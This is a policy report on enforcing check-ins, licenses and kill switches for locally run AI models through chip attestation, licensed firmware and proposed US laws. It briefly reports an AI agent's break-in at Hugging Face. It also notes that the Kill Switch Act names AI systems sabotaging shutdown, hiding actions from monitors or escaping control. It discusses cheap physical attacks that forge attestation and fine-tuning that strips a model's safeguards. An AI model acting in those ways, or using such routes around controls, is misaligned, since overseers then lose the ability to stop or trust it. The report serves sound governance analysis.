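*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how AMD's server processors attest to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. A small separate processor inside the chip measures the virtual machine's starting contents and signs a report of this measurement with a key derived from fuses set at the factory. The rest of the server's software can't read that key.

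### What a valid report means

A valid report means that a genuine device started exactly this software, but not that the software is safe. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". If somebody uses a flaw in an approved program to take control of it, the report still looks the same.

An exact fingerprint is a poor way to identify open-weight models, because people constantly round the weights to save memory or fine-tune them for new purposes, and every altered copy has a new fingerprint. A list of forbidden models would therefore be of little use, since anyone could evade it by changing a model slightly. A list of permitted models would work better, but it would exclude every private version, such as one a hospital had fine-tuned on its own records.

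The report also covers only one device. It doesn't show what the owner's other machines are running or what people do with the model's answers.

Even the identity of the device can be uncertain. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could divert a connection that uses attestation from a genuine server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. The team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The problem affects several products, including the system Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately. If a license server had the same weakness, a valid report would not prove which machine was on the other end of the connection.

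### Which hardware can attest to a model?

Most recent PCs contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip or equivalent firmware that keeps a record of the software the computer started. Windows 11 officially requires one. The record normally covers the early stages of start-up, not the programs and files a user opens later. Some operating systems can extend it to those files, which could include a model's weights. The license server would then have to approve the whole operating system as well as the model.

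TPMs have also had flaws. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes an error in the standard code that manufacturers base their TPMs on. The error could let an attacker read data stored in the module or stop the module from working, and AMD believes the firmware TPMs on its own platforms are affected.

Phones use attestation more routinely. A bank's app can ask Google or Apple for a signed statement that the phone is genuine and that nobody has altered the app. If the check fails, the bank can block the login. Game companies use the same services against cheating. On Windows 11 PCs, Riot Games' shooter *Valorant* requires a TPM and a setting that allows only signed system software to start.

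A phone could attest to a local model indirectly. The signed statement covers the app, and the app can check the model file's hash before loading it. This could work for a small model that a publisher distributes inside its own app. It wouldn't cover a different app that opened the same weights.

Servers can attest to more. Intel's SGX protects part of a program in a trusted execution environment, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Companies sell these features as confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Nvidia extends this protection to the chips that run AI models. The server processor and the GPU each produce a report, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only after both reports pass. The system then protects the weights, prompts and answers in memory and on the links between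 chips. *PAL*M* (2026) uses Intel TDX with an earlier Nvidia chip, the H100, to attest to properties of a large model.

| Hardware | What it can attest to | Does that include a model? |
|---|---|---|
| PC with a TPM | Software loaded at start-up | Only if the operating system also records the model file |
| Phone | The operating system and the app | Only if the app checks the model file |
| Gaming graphics card | No comparable feature | No |
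| Server with Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP | The virtual machine as it started | Yes, if the virtual machine contains or checks the model file |
| Nvidia data-center GPU (Hopper or Blackwell) | The GPU's firmware and settings | Yes, together with a server processor that attests |

The gap for gaming cards matters most, because they run the best models that individuals can use at home. A PC running Qwen3.6 27B could attest to its operating system, but the card doing most of the calculation couldn't attest to anything. Companies use these cards too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) mentions customers who bought gaming cards in large numbers and connected them to train AI, in breach of Nvidia's terms of service.

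Consumer hardware doesn't seem to be catching up. Intel has discontinued SGX on consumer processors. In October 2026 it said it would also drop SGX from servers after its upcoming Diamond Rapids chips and concentrate on TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. AMD removed memory encryption from some consumer Ryzen processors through a firmware update. *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (Roach, 2026) reports that the company then promised to bring it back in July after users complained. Memory encryption is not attestation, but a check-in requirement built on consumer security features would depend on manufacturers keeping them.

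### Physical attacks on server chips

Between autumn 2025 and September 2026, academic teams published four attacks on the server protections. All four require physical access to the machine but no expensive equipment.

| Attack | Published | Institutions | Equipment cost | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | KU Leuven, Birmingham | $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory |
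| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Up to $1,000 | Intel SGX, with older DDR4 memory |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Under $1,000 | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, Nvidia's GPU attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | KU Leuven, ETH Zurich, Durham, Google | Under $200 | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |

Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives the cost range for the first two attacks, which worked only on servers with DDR4 memory. A few weeks later, TEE.fail succeeded against DDR5, the memory in current servers. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, TEE.fail could extract the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker could also defeat Nvidia's check and run AI workloads without the protection it is meant to confirm.

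DDRop is the most serious of the four attacks for a check-in. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that DDRop's developers say it is the first attack of its kind to change protected data on an up-to-date Intel TDX system, rather than only read it. On TDX, a virtual machine under the attacker's control could pass the remote check as if it were a trusted one. The attacker must already control the server's software and have brief access to the hardware, but a server's owner has both.

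Some successful attacks have not been physical. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who combined flaws in the firmware of AMD's first SEV-SNP processors to extract the secret behind the signing keys, which also made it possible to forge reports on those chips.

### How did the manufacturers respond?

After the 2025 attacks, Intel and AMD pointed out that they had never promised protection against someone with physical access. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to mitigate TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also keeps such attacks out of scope, and lists the affected products as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6.

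In response to Battering RAM, Intel said that a memory encryption feature in some Xeon processors can add protection, and urged customers to guard their machines. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers confirmed that software and firmware updates can't fix the vulnerability.

AMD has some protection against physical attacks. Its current firmware checks for one type of memory tampering at start-up and includes the result in the attestation report. Asad and colleagues describe this check as a response to BadRAM, which predates the four attacks in the table. In November 2026, AMD also announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. This suggests that AMD considers such protection worth selling, but the Versal chips are for specialized security-critical systems, not ordinary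 PCs or AI servers.

A full fix for the attacks of 2025 would require new hardware. Sakurai (2026) argues in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for this fix isn't realistic at present. The consumer version of SGX resisted this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

### The user has the machine

Chipmakers exclude physical attacks because they designed these products mainly for cloud computing. A hospital that rents a server, for example, wants to keep its data secret from the server's owner. Asad and colleagues explain that AMD's design is meant to protect against the owner's software but assumes the owner won't physically tamper with a running machine. This is a reasonable assumption for a large cloud company, which guards its buildings and would lose customers if it were caught attacking them.

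A check-in reverses these roles, because the model's publisher wants the proof and the user has the machine. The user can open the case at home, unsupervised and with no time limit. The requirement is supposed to control whoever has the machine, but that is the one party manufacturers assume will behave.

Sakurai's proposed defense relies on machines in guarded buildings being harder to attack. The organization managing a machine would issue a certificate for its processor's unique identification number, and a remote customer would check both the certificate and the normal attestation report. In tests on Intel hardware, this added about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar system for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud providers.

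This is useful to someone who trusts the organization. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's machines. In a check-in for a local model, the user would often be the organization that signs the certificate, so the publisher would learn only that the user vouches for their own computer.

Physical attacks are still harder to spread than software cracks. An attacker who wants to forge reports may have to repeat the work on each machine, much as console owners must each modify their own console. The prices in the table also exclude the server and the expertise. A manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, although Sakurai notes that somebody has to report the problem first and that revocation may take time. Attestation could therefore deter a company that has signed a contract and would rather not have its staff secretly modify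 servers.

The outcome is worse for a publisher who relies on attestation to keep a model's weights secret. A successful attack on one machine could reveal the weights, and other people could then copy them without attacking any hardware themselves. Revoking the compromised machine's certificate would not make the weights secret again.

### Attestation needs somebody who can refuse

A failed attestation doesn't by itself stop a computer from doing anything. It matters when the company asking for proof controls something the user wants and can't easily get elsewhere. A bank can deny a customer access to their account, for example, and players can't play *Valorant* online without passing attestation.

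A publisher of closed weights can be in the same position. With the encrypted CryptoTensors format, for example, a user whose machine fails the key server's check can't open the model. The publisher can refuse again the next time the model is loaded, as long as neither the key nor the decrypted weights have leaked from the protected part of the machine by then.

A publisher that releases open weights has already given users everything they need to run the model. Suppose a license requires every computer running a certain model to attest once a day. A user has two computers, and one of them attests every day. The user copies the 15-gigabyte model file to the second and never connects that computer to the internet. The license server keeps receiving valid reports from the first computer and gets no sign that the second exists. Better chips wouldn't change this, because nobody asks the second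 computer for a report.

The publisher could withhold other benefits, such as updates or technical support, from users who don't attest, which might persuade a business to comply. This would have little effect on somebody who is content with the current version, and none if another host offers the same weights. Online services could also block devices without the right credentials, and a chip could be designed not to run without permission, but those measures control access to a service or a processor rather than to the weights.

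### What guarded data centers could achieve

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines how countries could check whether others were following an agreement on AI. It notes that Nvidia's Hopper chips were never meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. To support attestation, it therefore proposes putting the hardware in buildings that both sides have inspected and continue to monitor, rather than relying on chips alone to resist their owners.

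One version would work roughly as follows:

1. Inspectors confirm which equipment is in a country's data center and how it is connected. Cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors then watch for tampering.
2. The country trains or runs its models there. The chips attest to the software and produce a cryptographic commitment for each piece of data, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it.
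3. The country later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a second data center on neutral territory, which both sides have also inspected.
4. Software there confirms that the data match the earlier commitments and tests whether the country followed the rules.
5. Both sides see the results, and the neutral center deletes the data.

The inspectors never see the models or the prompts. The country can't substitute harmless data afterwards, because that data wouldn't match the commitments. Chips could also answer a cryptographic signal every few seconds, leaving little time to tamper with them unnoticed. Harack and colleagues caution that AI chips often break down or need maintenance, so a missing answer wouldn't prove cheating.

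They judge that countries can't yet verify rules about computations in data centers, but could after five years of serious effort. Adding new mechanisms to AI chips would take several years, since the chips would have to be designed, produced and installed in large numbers. Monitoring equipment elsewhere in a data center, such as in its network, might take only months to develop and deploy. Security is a harder problem. They say no civilian AI data center today is believed able to resist a serious attack by a state with strong cyber capabilities.

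The scheme also can't by itself verify computations that use outside tools such as the internet, because data could enter or leave through those tools. This is a large exception because AI agents now routinely browse the web and use other online services.

These conclusions could apply to models such as Kimi K3, which need server hardware, if their users accepted inspections. They are much less useful for laptops. Harack and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons as limited even after five years, partly because the devices are mobile and their owners want to keep them secret. Ordinary laptops are less sensitive, but there are far too many for inspectors to visit, and their owners could reasonably object to cameras at home.

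A country can open one system to inspection while keeping a second one secret, which Harack and colleagues describe as the central difficulty in verifying digital infrastructure. Electricity records can help reveal an undeclared data center, because thousands of AI chips use a great deal of power, but they wouldn't reveal a home computer with a gaming card, which uses less than an electric kettle. Harack and colleagues note that the most powerful consumer cards are nearly as capable as specialized AI chips, so an agreement might have to govern those cards too, or limit their AI abilities in the hardware itself.

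## Can an AI chip be made to need a license?

Chipmakers could probably build AI chips that stop computing without a current license, and one published design might work on some existing chips after an update. The license would apply to any model run on a chip, but only if the chip's maker had added the check. A computing allowance meant to limit the training of large models would barely limit the use of a finished one. The US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, which is different from requiring a license to operate them.

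### One license, step by step

The simplest design comes from *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024). It uses offline licensing, in which the chip itself verifies a signed permission and so doesn't need a constant connection:

1. The chip's owner sends a regulator the chip's identification number. An email would be enough.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a small file containing the chip's number, a license number and an allowance.
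3. When the chip starts, it verifies the signature, confirms that the file is for this chip, and checks that the license number is higher than any it has already used.
4. The chip permanently records the license number, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it refuses to compute anything.

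The allowance is a number of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's operations. Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about 6.8 days on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The meter therefore measures roughly how long the chip has been in use, but not what it was used for. Petrie considers this enough because the aim is only to switch chips on or off.

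A chip could also slow down instead of stopping, as Gomes proposes. In 2021, Nvidia limited the speed of cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. Petrie expects a license check to be simpler than that limit, because the chip wouldn't have to recognize what kind of work it was doing. The mining limit is not an encouraging precedent, though, because miners had recovered full speed by mid-2022.

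### What the chip needs

Petrie's check would be part of the firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the chip. It depends on three security features:

- **Firmware verification:** the chip runs only firmware that its manufacturer has signed. Otherwise the owner could load a version without the check.
- **Rollback protection:** the chip rejects firmware older than a recorded version, so the owner can't go back to a release from before licensing began.
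- **Secure permanent memory:** the chip keeps a record of used licenses that survives a restart and that the owner can't easily alter.

Attestation, duplicate meters and tamper-evident packaging would add protection beyond the three essential features. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that its H100, a data-center chip, already has all three essential features, although Petrie could not tell how much secure memory was free.

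Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six, and that the system could be on new and existing chips within a year. A more secure version built into the hardware would take two to four years. These were rough estimates, made without access to the chips' internal designs. More than two years later, nobody seems to have announced a working system.

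Petrie concedes that the firmware design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but suggests that these might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Researchers have since published attacks on server chips using equipment that cost between $50 and $1,000. These attacks targeted other protections, so they don't show that a license meter would be as cheap to defeat, but they make the assumption about expense look optimistic. If attacks are hard to repeat, that would hinder a company training a large model on thousands of chips more than it would hinder someone who needs only one chip to run a finished model.

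A mistake in the firmware could spread more easily. If the manufacturer signed a release with a flawed license check, chips that had not yet moved to a later version could run that release indefinitely. Petrie therefore recommends testing firmware thoroughly before each release and rewarding people who report flaws.

### Why the design suits data centers better than homes

Secure memory is scarce. Petrie suggests using spare electronic fuses, which a chip can change only once, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them free. If each license uses one fuse and the chip has 100 to spare over a five-year life, each license must last about 18 days on average, or about 61 days if the chip has only 30. Longer licenses make revocation slower, as longer-lived tokens do with an ordinary license server.

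In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its allowance when it loses power. This hardly matters in a data center where chips run for months. But a gaming PC switched on every day would need a new license every day and run out of its 100 fuses in a little over three months.

Petrie offers an alternative for chips without secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it produces a request containing random data, much like the challenge in attestation, and the owner gets the regulator to sign it. The chip then doesn't need a record of past licenses, but the owner needs a new signature at every start, which removes much of the advantage of an offline license.

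### Who would hold the keys?

The security of Petrie's design depends on two secret keys. The regulator uses one to sign licenses, so anyone who stole it could produce valid licenses for every chip. The manufacturer uses the other to sign the firmware, which contains the public key that the chip uses to recognize the regulator. Someone with the manufacturer's key could therefore sign firmware that removes the check or accepts licenses from a different regulator.

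Petrie argues that chipmakers shouldn't decide who gets a license, partly because they might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. Chipmakers could still deliver the licenses through their existing servers. Petrie doesn't choose a regulator.

Several regulators could share the decision. If a license needed signatures from two out of three, a thief would have to steal two keys, and no regulator could block a license alone. But the manufacturer's key would be as powerful as before, so a government that could order the manufacturer to sign new firmware might still overrule the others.

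A later proposal, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), aims to address both this problem and physical attacks. It would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could monitor all data going into and out of the chip. The design would be open source, so rival governments could inspect it. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys, and its makers could also set it to destroy the chip.

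The second processor could enforce rules as well as verify claims. The power to change these rules could belong to the chip's owner alone, to a group of states voting together, or to others in between. The device might stop working unless it installed a firmware update every three months, although the people in charge could change that interval.

This would allow more selective licenses than Petrie's earlier design. For example, a device could require an unexpired license only for computations above a certain size. It could also encrypt a model's weights so that only approved devices could decrypt them. That could help a developer control closed weights on a customer's premises, but not weights it had already published.

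Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but say that early ones may have to compromise on security. They want the enclosure to resist tampering by determined governments, a much higher standard than today's chips meet. Another limitation they list is that the mechanism could govern only the most advanced AI systems.

### A pause button

A regulator could also use licensing to pause AI. If it stopped issuing licenses to everyone, each licensed chip would halt when its allowance ran out. Petrie suggests that regulators could delay licenses broadly if developers found very dangerous capabilities in an advanced model.

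If regulators stopped issuing 18-day licenses, renewal dates were evenly spread and owners had no spare licenses, half the chips would stop working within nine days and the rest within 18. But an owner who had saved six extra licenses for each chip could keep using the chips for another 108 days. To discourage this, Petrie proposes that regulators require proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more.

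A pause of this kind would stop a hospital's model as well as a dangerous training run, because the meter can't distinguish between them. The flexible design could instead block only training above a set amount of computation, or require several states to approve a large new training run, while existing models continued to work. This would help governments pause the development of AI, but it wouldn't help them withdraw a finished model from the people already running it.

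### How much can one license run?

Suppose a regulator sets the allowance in arithmetic operations instead of clock cycles, with the aim of limiting large training runs. A chip that does about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second can perform this many in 30 days:

10<sup>15</sup> × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations.

A language model needs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter it uses to produce a word fragment. A model that uses 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>10</sup> operations per fragment. One month's license would cover at most

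(2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup>) / (6 × 10<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 43 billion fragments.

That is enough text for more than 300,000 novels of 100,000 words each. Real output would be lower because a chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory, but even at 1% of the maximum, the chip could produce more than 3,000 novels a month. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per fragment and needs several chips, but each chip's allowance would still cover about 12 billion fragments.

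Training a large model takes far more computation than running one. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would use up the monthly allowances of about 39,000 chips. A regulator could therefore notice a large training run from the number of licenses one customer requested. Someone running a finished model might need only one license, and would look like any other customer with a single chip.

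The regulator could make the allowance smaller, but limiting our example model to a million fragments a month would mean allowing 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations, which the chip could use up in one minute. The owner would have almost no time left to use the chip for anything else, and the model could still write about seven novels' worth of text each month.

A month-long license also gives a chip enough time to fine-tune a model. The 10,000-step attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 processor-hours, about 5% of what one processor can run in a month. Removing a check-in requirement that was trained into a model would probably take much less processor time.

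A regulator can stop a local model by withholding the chip's license completely, but limiting computation is a poor way to control what people do with a model. The regulator would have to decide who may have a working chip, which would require some evidence about the user.

### Which chips would a license cover?

No single chipmaker or government could bring all the hardware that runs local models under a license.

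| Hardware | What a license would require |
|---|---|
| New data-center chips | The manufacturer adds the check |
| Data-center chips already in use | The owner installs new firmware |
| Gaming cards | The manufacturer adds the check and allows for frequent restarts |
| Laptops and phones | Makers of general-purpose processors add the check |
| Chips from other countries | Those countries' governments or manufacturers cooperate |

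Petrie suggests that governments could require owners of existing data-center chips to install the new firmware. If that wasn't possible, governments could make it easier for owners who installed it to get approval for future chip purchases, and manufacturers could make installation a condition of the warranty. These incentives might persuade a large cloud company that regularly buys more chips. They would matter less to someone who had already bought a server, kept it offline and didn't plan to buy another.

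Gaming cards and laptops are the largest gap in licensing for local models. Extending a licensing rule from data centers to laptops would in effect mean licensing personal computers, because a laptop can run a small model on its ordinary processor, and disabling that processor would disable the whole computer.

Chips from other countries create a similar gap. Some Chinese companies, for instance, design their own AI chips, and an American licensing rule wouldn't make them add a check. If only American chips needed licenses, some customers would also have a reason to buy elsewhere. Partly for this reason, the flexible design lets several states share control, but they would first have to agree to use it.

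### A location check is not a license

A location check is meant to establish where a chip is, usually to catch smuggling. It doesn't by itself grant or revoke the chip's permission to work.

One method measures how quickly a chip answers a signal from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, the signal has made the journey twice, so the greatest possible distance in kilometers is

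*d* = 200,000 × *t* / 2.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause a delay. Even a fast reply doesn't show which model the chip is running or who is using it.

Designers could combine a location check with a license. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would not operate unless they could prove they were near trusted landmarks. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a US lawmaker's 2025 proposal to pair location checks with restrictions on starting the chip. But a government can require location checks without those restrictions, as the bill now before Congress mostly does.

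### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop companies from smuggling advanced American chips to China. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*, the original bill required tracking technology and left open further measures, including remote kill switches.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 allows several kinds of "chip security mechanism". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's definition, which covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and includes periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism for chips that companies export or transfer within a foreign country. It could choose audits, which would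 not require any changes to the chips.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips before a scheduled inspection and that the deadlines are too long. A bigger limitation for local models is that the bill's main requirement covers chips sent abroad, so it wouldn't apply to an American running a model on a chip bought and used in the United States. The government could also know that a chip was in an approved country without knowing whether somebody there had removed a model's safeguards.

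Lawmakers have tried to add the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson described a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (CNA, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026).

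The chip measures proposed for the defense bill would combine the Chip Security Act with restrictions on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the measures for the first time on December 3 (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders could publish the full defense bill within days, but both chambers must still pass the final text and the president must sign it.

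Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes two forecasts. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, said there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants the military spending.

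Supporters say the aim is to track chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that exported chips "should be tagged so we can tell what country" they go to. When the bill's sponsors introduced it, they said the necessary technology already existed.

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia, a member of the association, told him privately that tracking was feasible. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review, Foster remembers the reaction of Nvidia's representatives as "yeah, of course we can do this."

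Foster acknowledges that they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's questions. Still, the account is plausible. The toughest option in the bill would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Nvidia already sells chips that can work with roughly this kind of software. The association's description, "untested", may be fairer for hardware that must resist an owner trying to hide it. Neither Foster's account nor the association's objection concerns chips that need a license to operate, so they provide little evidence about whether Petrie's design would work.

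### Nvidia's position

Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches since at least August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. Reber denied that Nvidia's chips contain any and argued that adding them would give hackers a single point of attack. He compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with a built-in way for officials to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the Clipper Chip.

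The post is mainly about controls that could disable a chip remotely without its user's knowledge. An offline license would differ because owners would know about it and the chip would shut off without a remote command. But the objection to single points of failure still applies. Anyone who stole the regulator's key could license every smuggled chip, and if the licensing office stopped working for long enough, lawful owners' chips would shut off.

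Nvidia also has commercial reasons to resist restrictions that might put off customers. Petrie suggests that governments could change this incentive by letting chipmakers sell licensed chips to buyers whom export controls would otherwise exclude.

Nvidia prefers software that customers install themselves. In December 2025, it announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as optional and unable to change how a chip works. A program on the customer's server sends measurements such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The released version covers three generations of data-center chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin) but not gaming cards. On the two newer generations, it can also use attestation to check daily for altered firmware, according to Nvidia.

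EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service also uses communication delays and data from the server to assess whether a chip is at an authorized site.

On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which had been optional. Neoclouds are newer companies that specialize in renting out AI computing. The service then covered more than 100,000 data-center chips. Earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to qualify as official partners.

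This is a check-in because the customer's server reports to Nvidia, but the software only reads data and can't stop the chips from computing. A company that refused to install it might lose its partner status or have trouble buying more chips, but the chips it already had would keep running whatever models the company chose.

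## What does the law ask of models outside their developer's control?

No US law seems to require developers to be able to switch off copies of a model that other people run on their own machines. The main federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would apply to companies that host large models for customers, but probably not to companies that only publish weights. A law could instead forbid users from removing a check. Existing rules of this kind are meant to protect copyrighted works, and it is unclear whether they apply to a model's weights.

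| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on copies other people have downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Bill in committee | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill introduced in July | Not specified in the sponsor's summary |
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | Excluded from the duty to shut down |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | No duty to shut down |
| AI Act (EU) | In force | Regulators can request a recall |

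### Who would the AI Kill Switch Act cover?

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), an AI system is "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" only if it meets three conditions:

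1. It operates the technology, or a system that incorporates it.
2. It makes the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism."
3. Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

A company that only posts weights would struggle to meet any of these conditions. The phrase "other similar mechanism" might conceivably include a download page, but the company would still have to operate the model and earn $500 million from it. Lieu said in August that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, because after a release "people just take them" and change whatever they want (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He didn't rule out making such models part of an alert system later.

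None of the three conditions requires the company to have trained the model. The law could therefore cover a cloud company that hosted someone else's open-weight model and earned enough from it, even if it did not cover the model's developer.

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update both definitions, which could change who is covered. One factor to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available", but the bill doesn't specify whether this should count for or against coverage. Because nobody can recall open-weight models, a Secretary could decide either that they need to be covered or that covering them is pointless.

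The updates could not remove an exemption for anyone who operates or supplies the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The exemption would cover a university laboratory that ran Kimi K3 on its own server, but not a publisher whose license allows commercial use, as most open-weight licenses do.

### What would shutting down a downloaded model mean?

Some companies both host a model and publish its weights, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K3. If such a company met all the bill's conditions, it would have to be able to stop the model's computation, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the technology down. The bill doesn't specify whether "the technology" means only the copies on the company's servers or every copy.

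Under the narrow reading, the company could comply by switching off its own servers, even if downloaded copies kept running. The wording partly supports this reading, because the company must be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", and a copy on a stranger's computer arguably no longer belongs to the company. Under the broad reading, no company could publish a covered model's weights and still comply. Adding a check-in wouldn't change this, because users could run the weights without it.

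The narrow reading seems more likely, given Lieu's statement about open weights. But in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) lists what a kill switch would shut off as one of the matters that remain dangerously unclear.

The bill would also let the Secretary order a shutdown after a "covered incident". Such an incident could be an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor or escaping control. It could also be unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the weights, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A publisher of open weights usually couldn't notify the people running them, because it doesn't know who they are.

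Fines would be up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating an emergency order. At the higher rate, 25 days of violations would cost a company $500 million, the minimum it must earn from the technology in a year for the law to cover it. The fines give a company that can comply a strong incentive to do so, but they don't apply to an individual who keeps running a downloaded copy.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends.

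### Stopping a hosted model in June 2026

A hosted model is much easier to stop than one running on local hardware. On June 12, for example, the Commerce Department issued an order under export controls that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. James explains in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that Anthropic cut off all its customers, not just foreign nationals, because it couldn't verify nationality in real time. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

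The department had to deal with only one company, and Anthropic didn't need a check-in because every query already went through servers it could control.

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors say the department had to use an export law "awkwardly" because of the models' hacking abilities, and they present their bill as a better solution. But the bill's emergency power applies only after a covered incident has occurred, so a dangerous ability alone might not justify an order.

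The bill also might not have covered the other event that prompted it, a July break-in at Hugging Face by an AI agent built on OpenAI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and concerns systems that companies offer to others, while the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released.

### A rival bill that covers developers

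The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced, would apply to any company that trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, whether the company hosts the model or publishes its weights.

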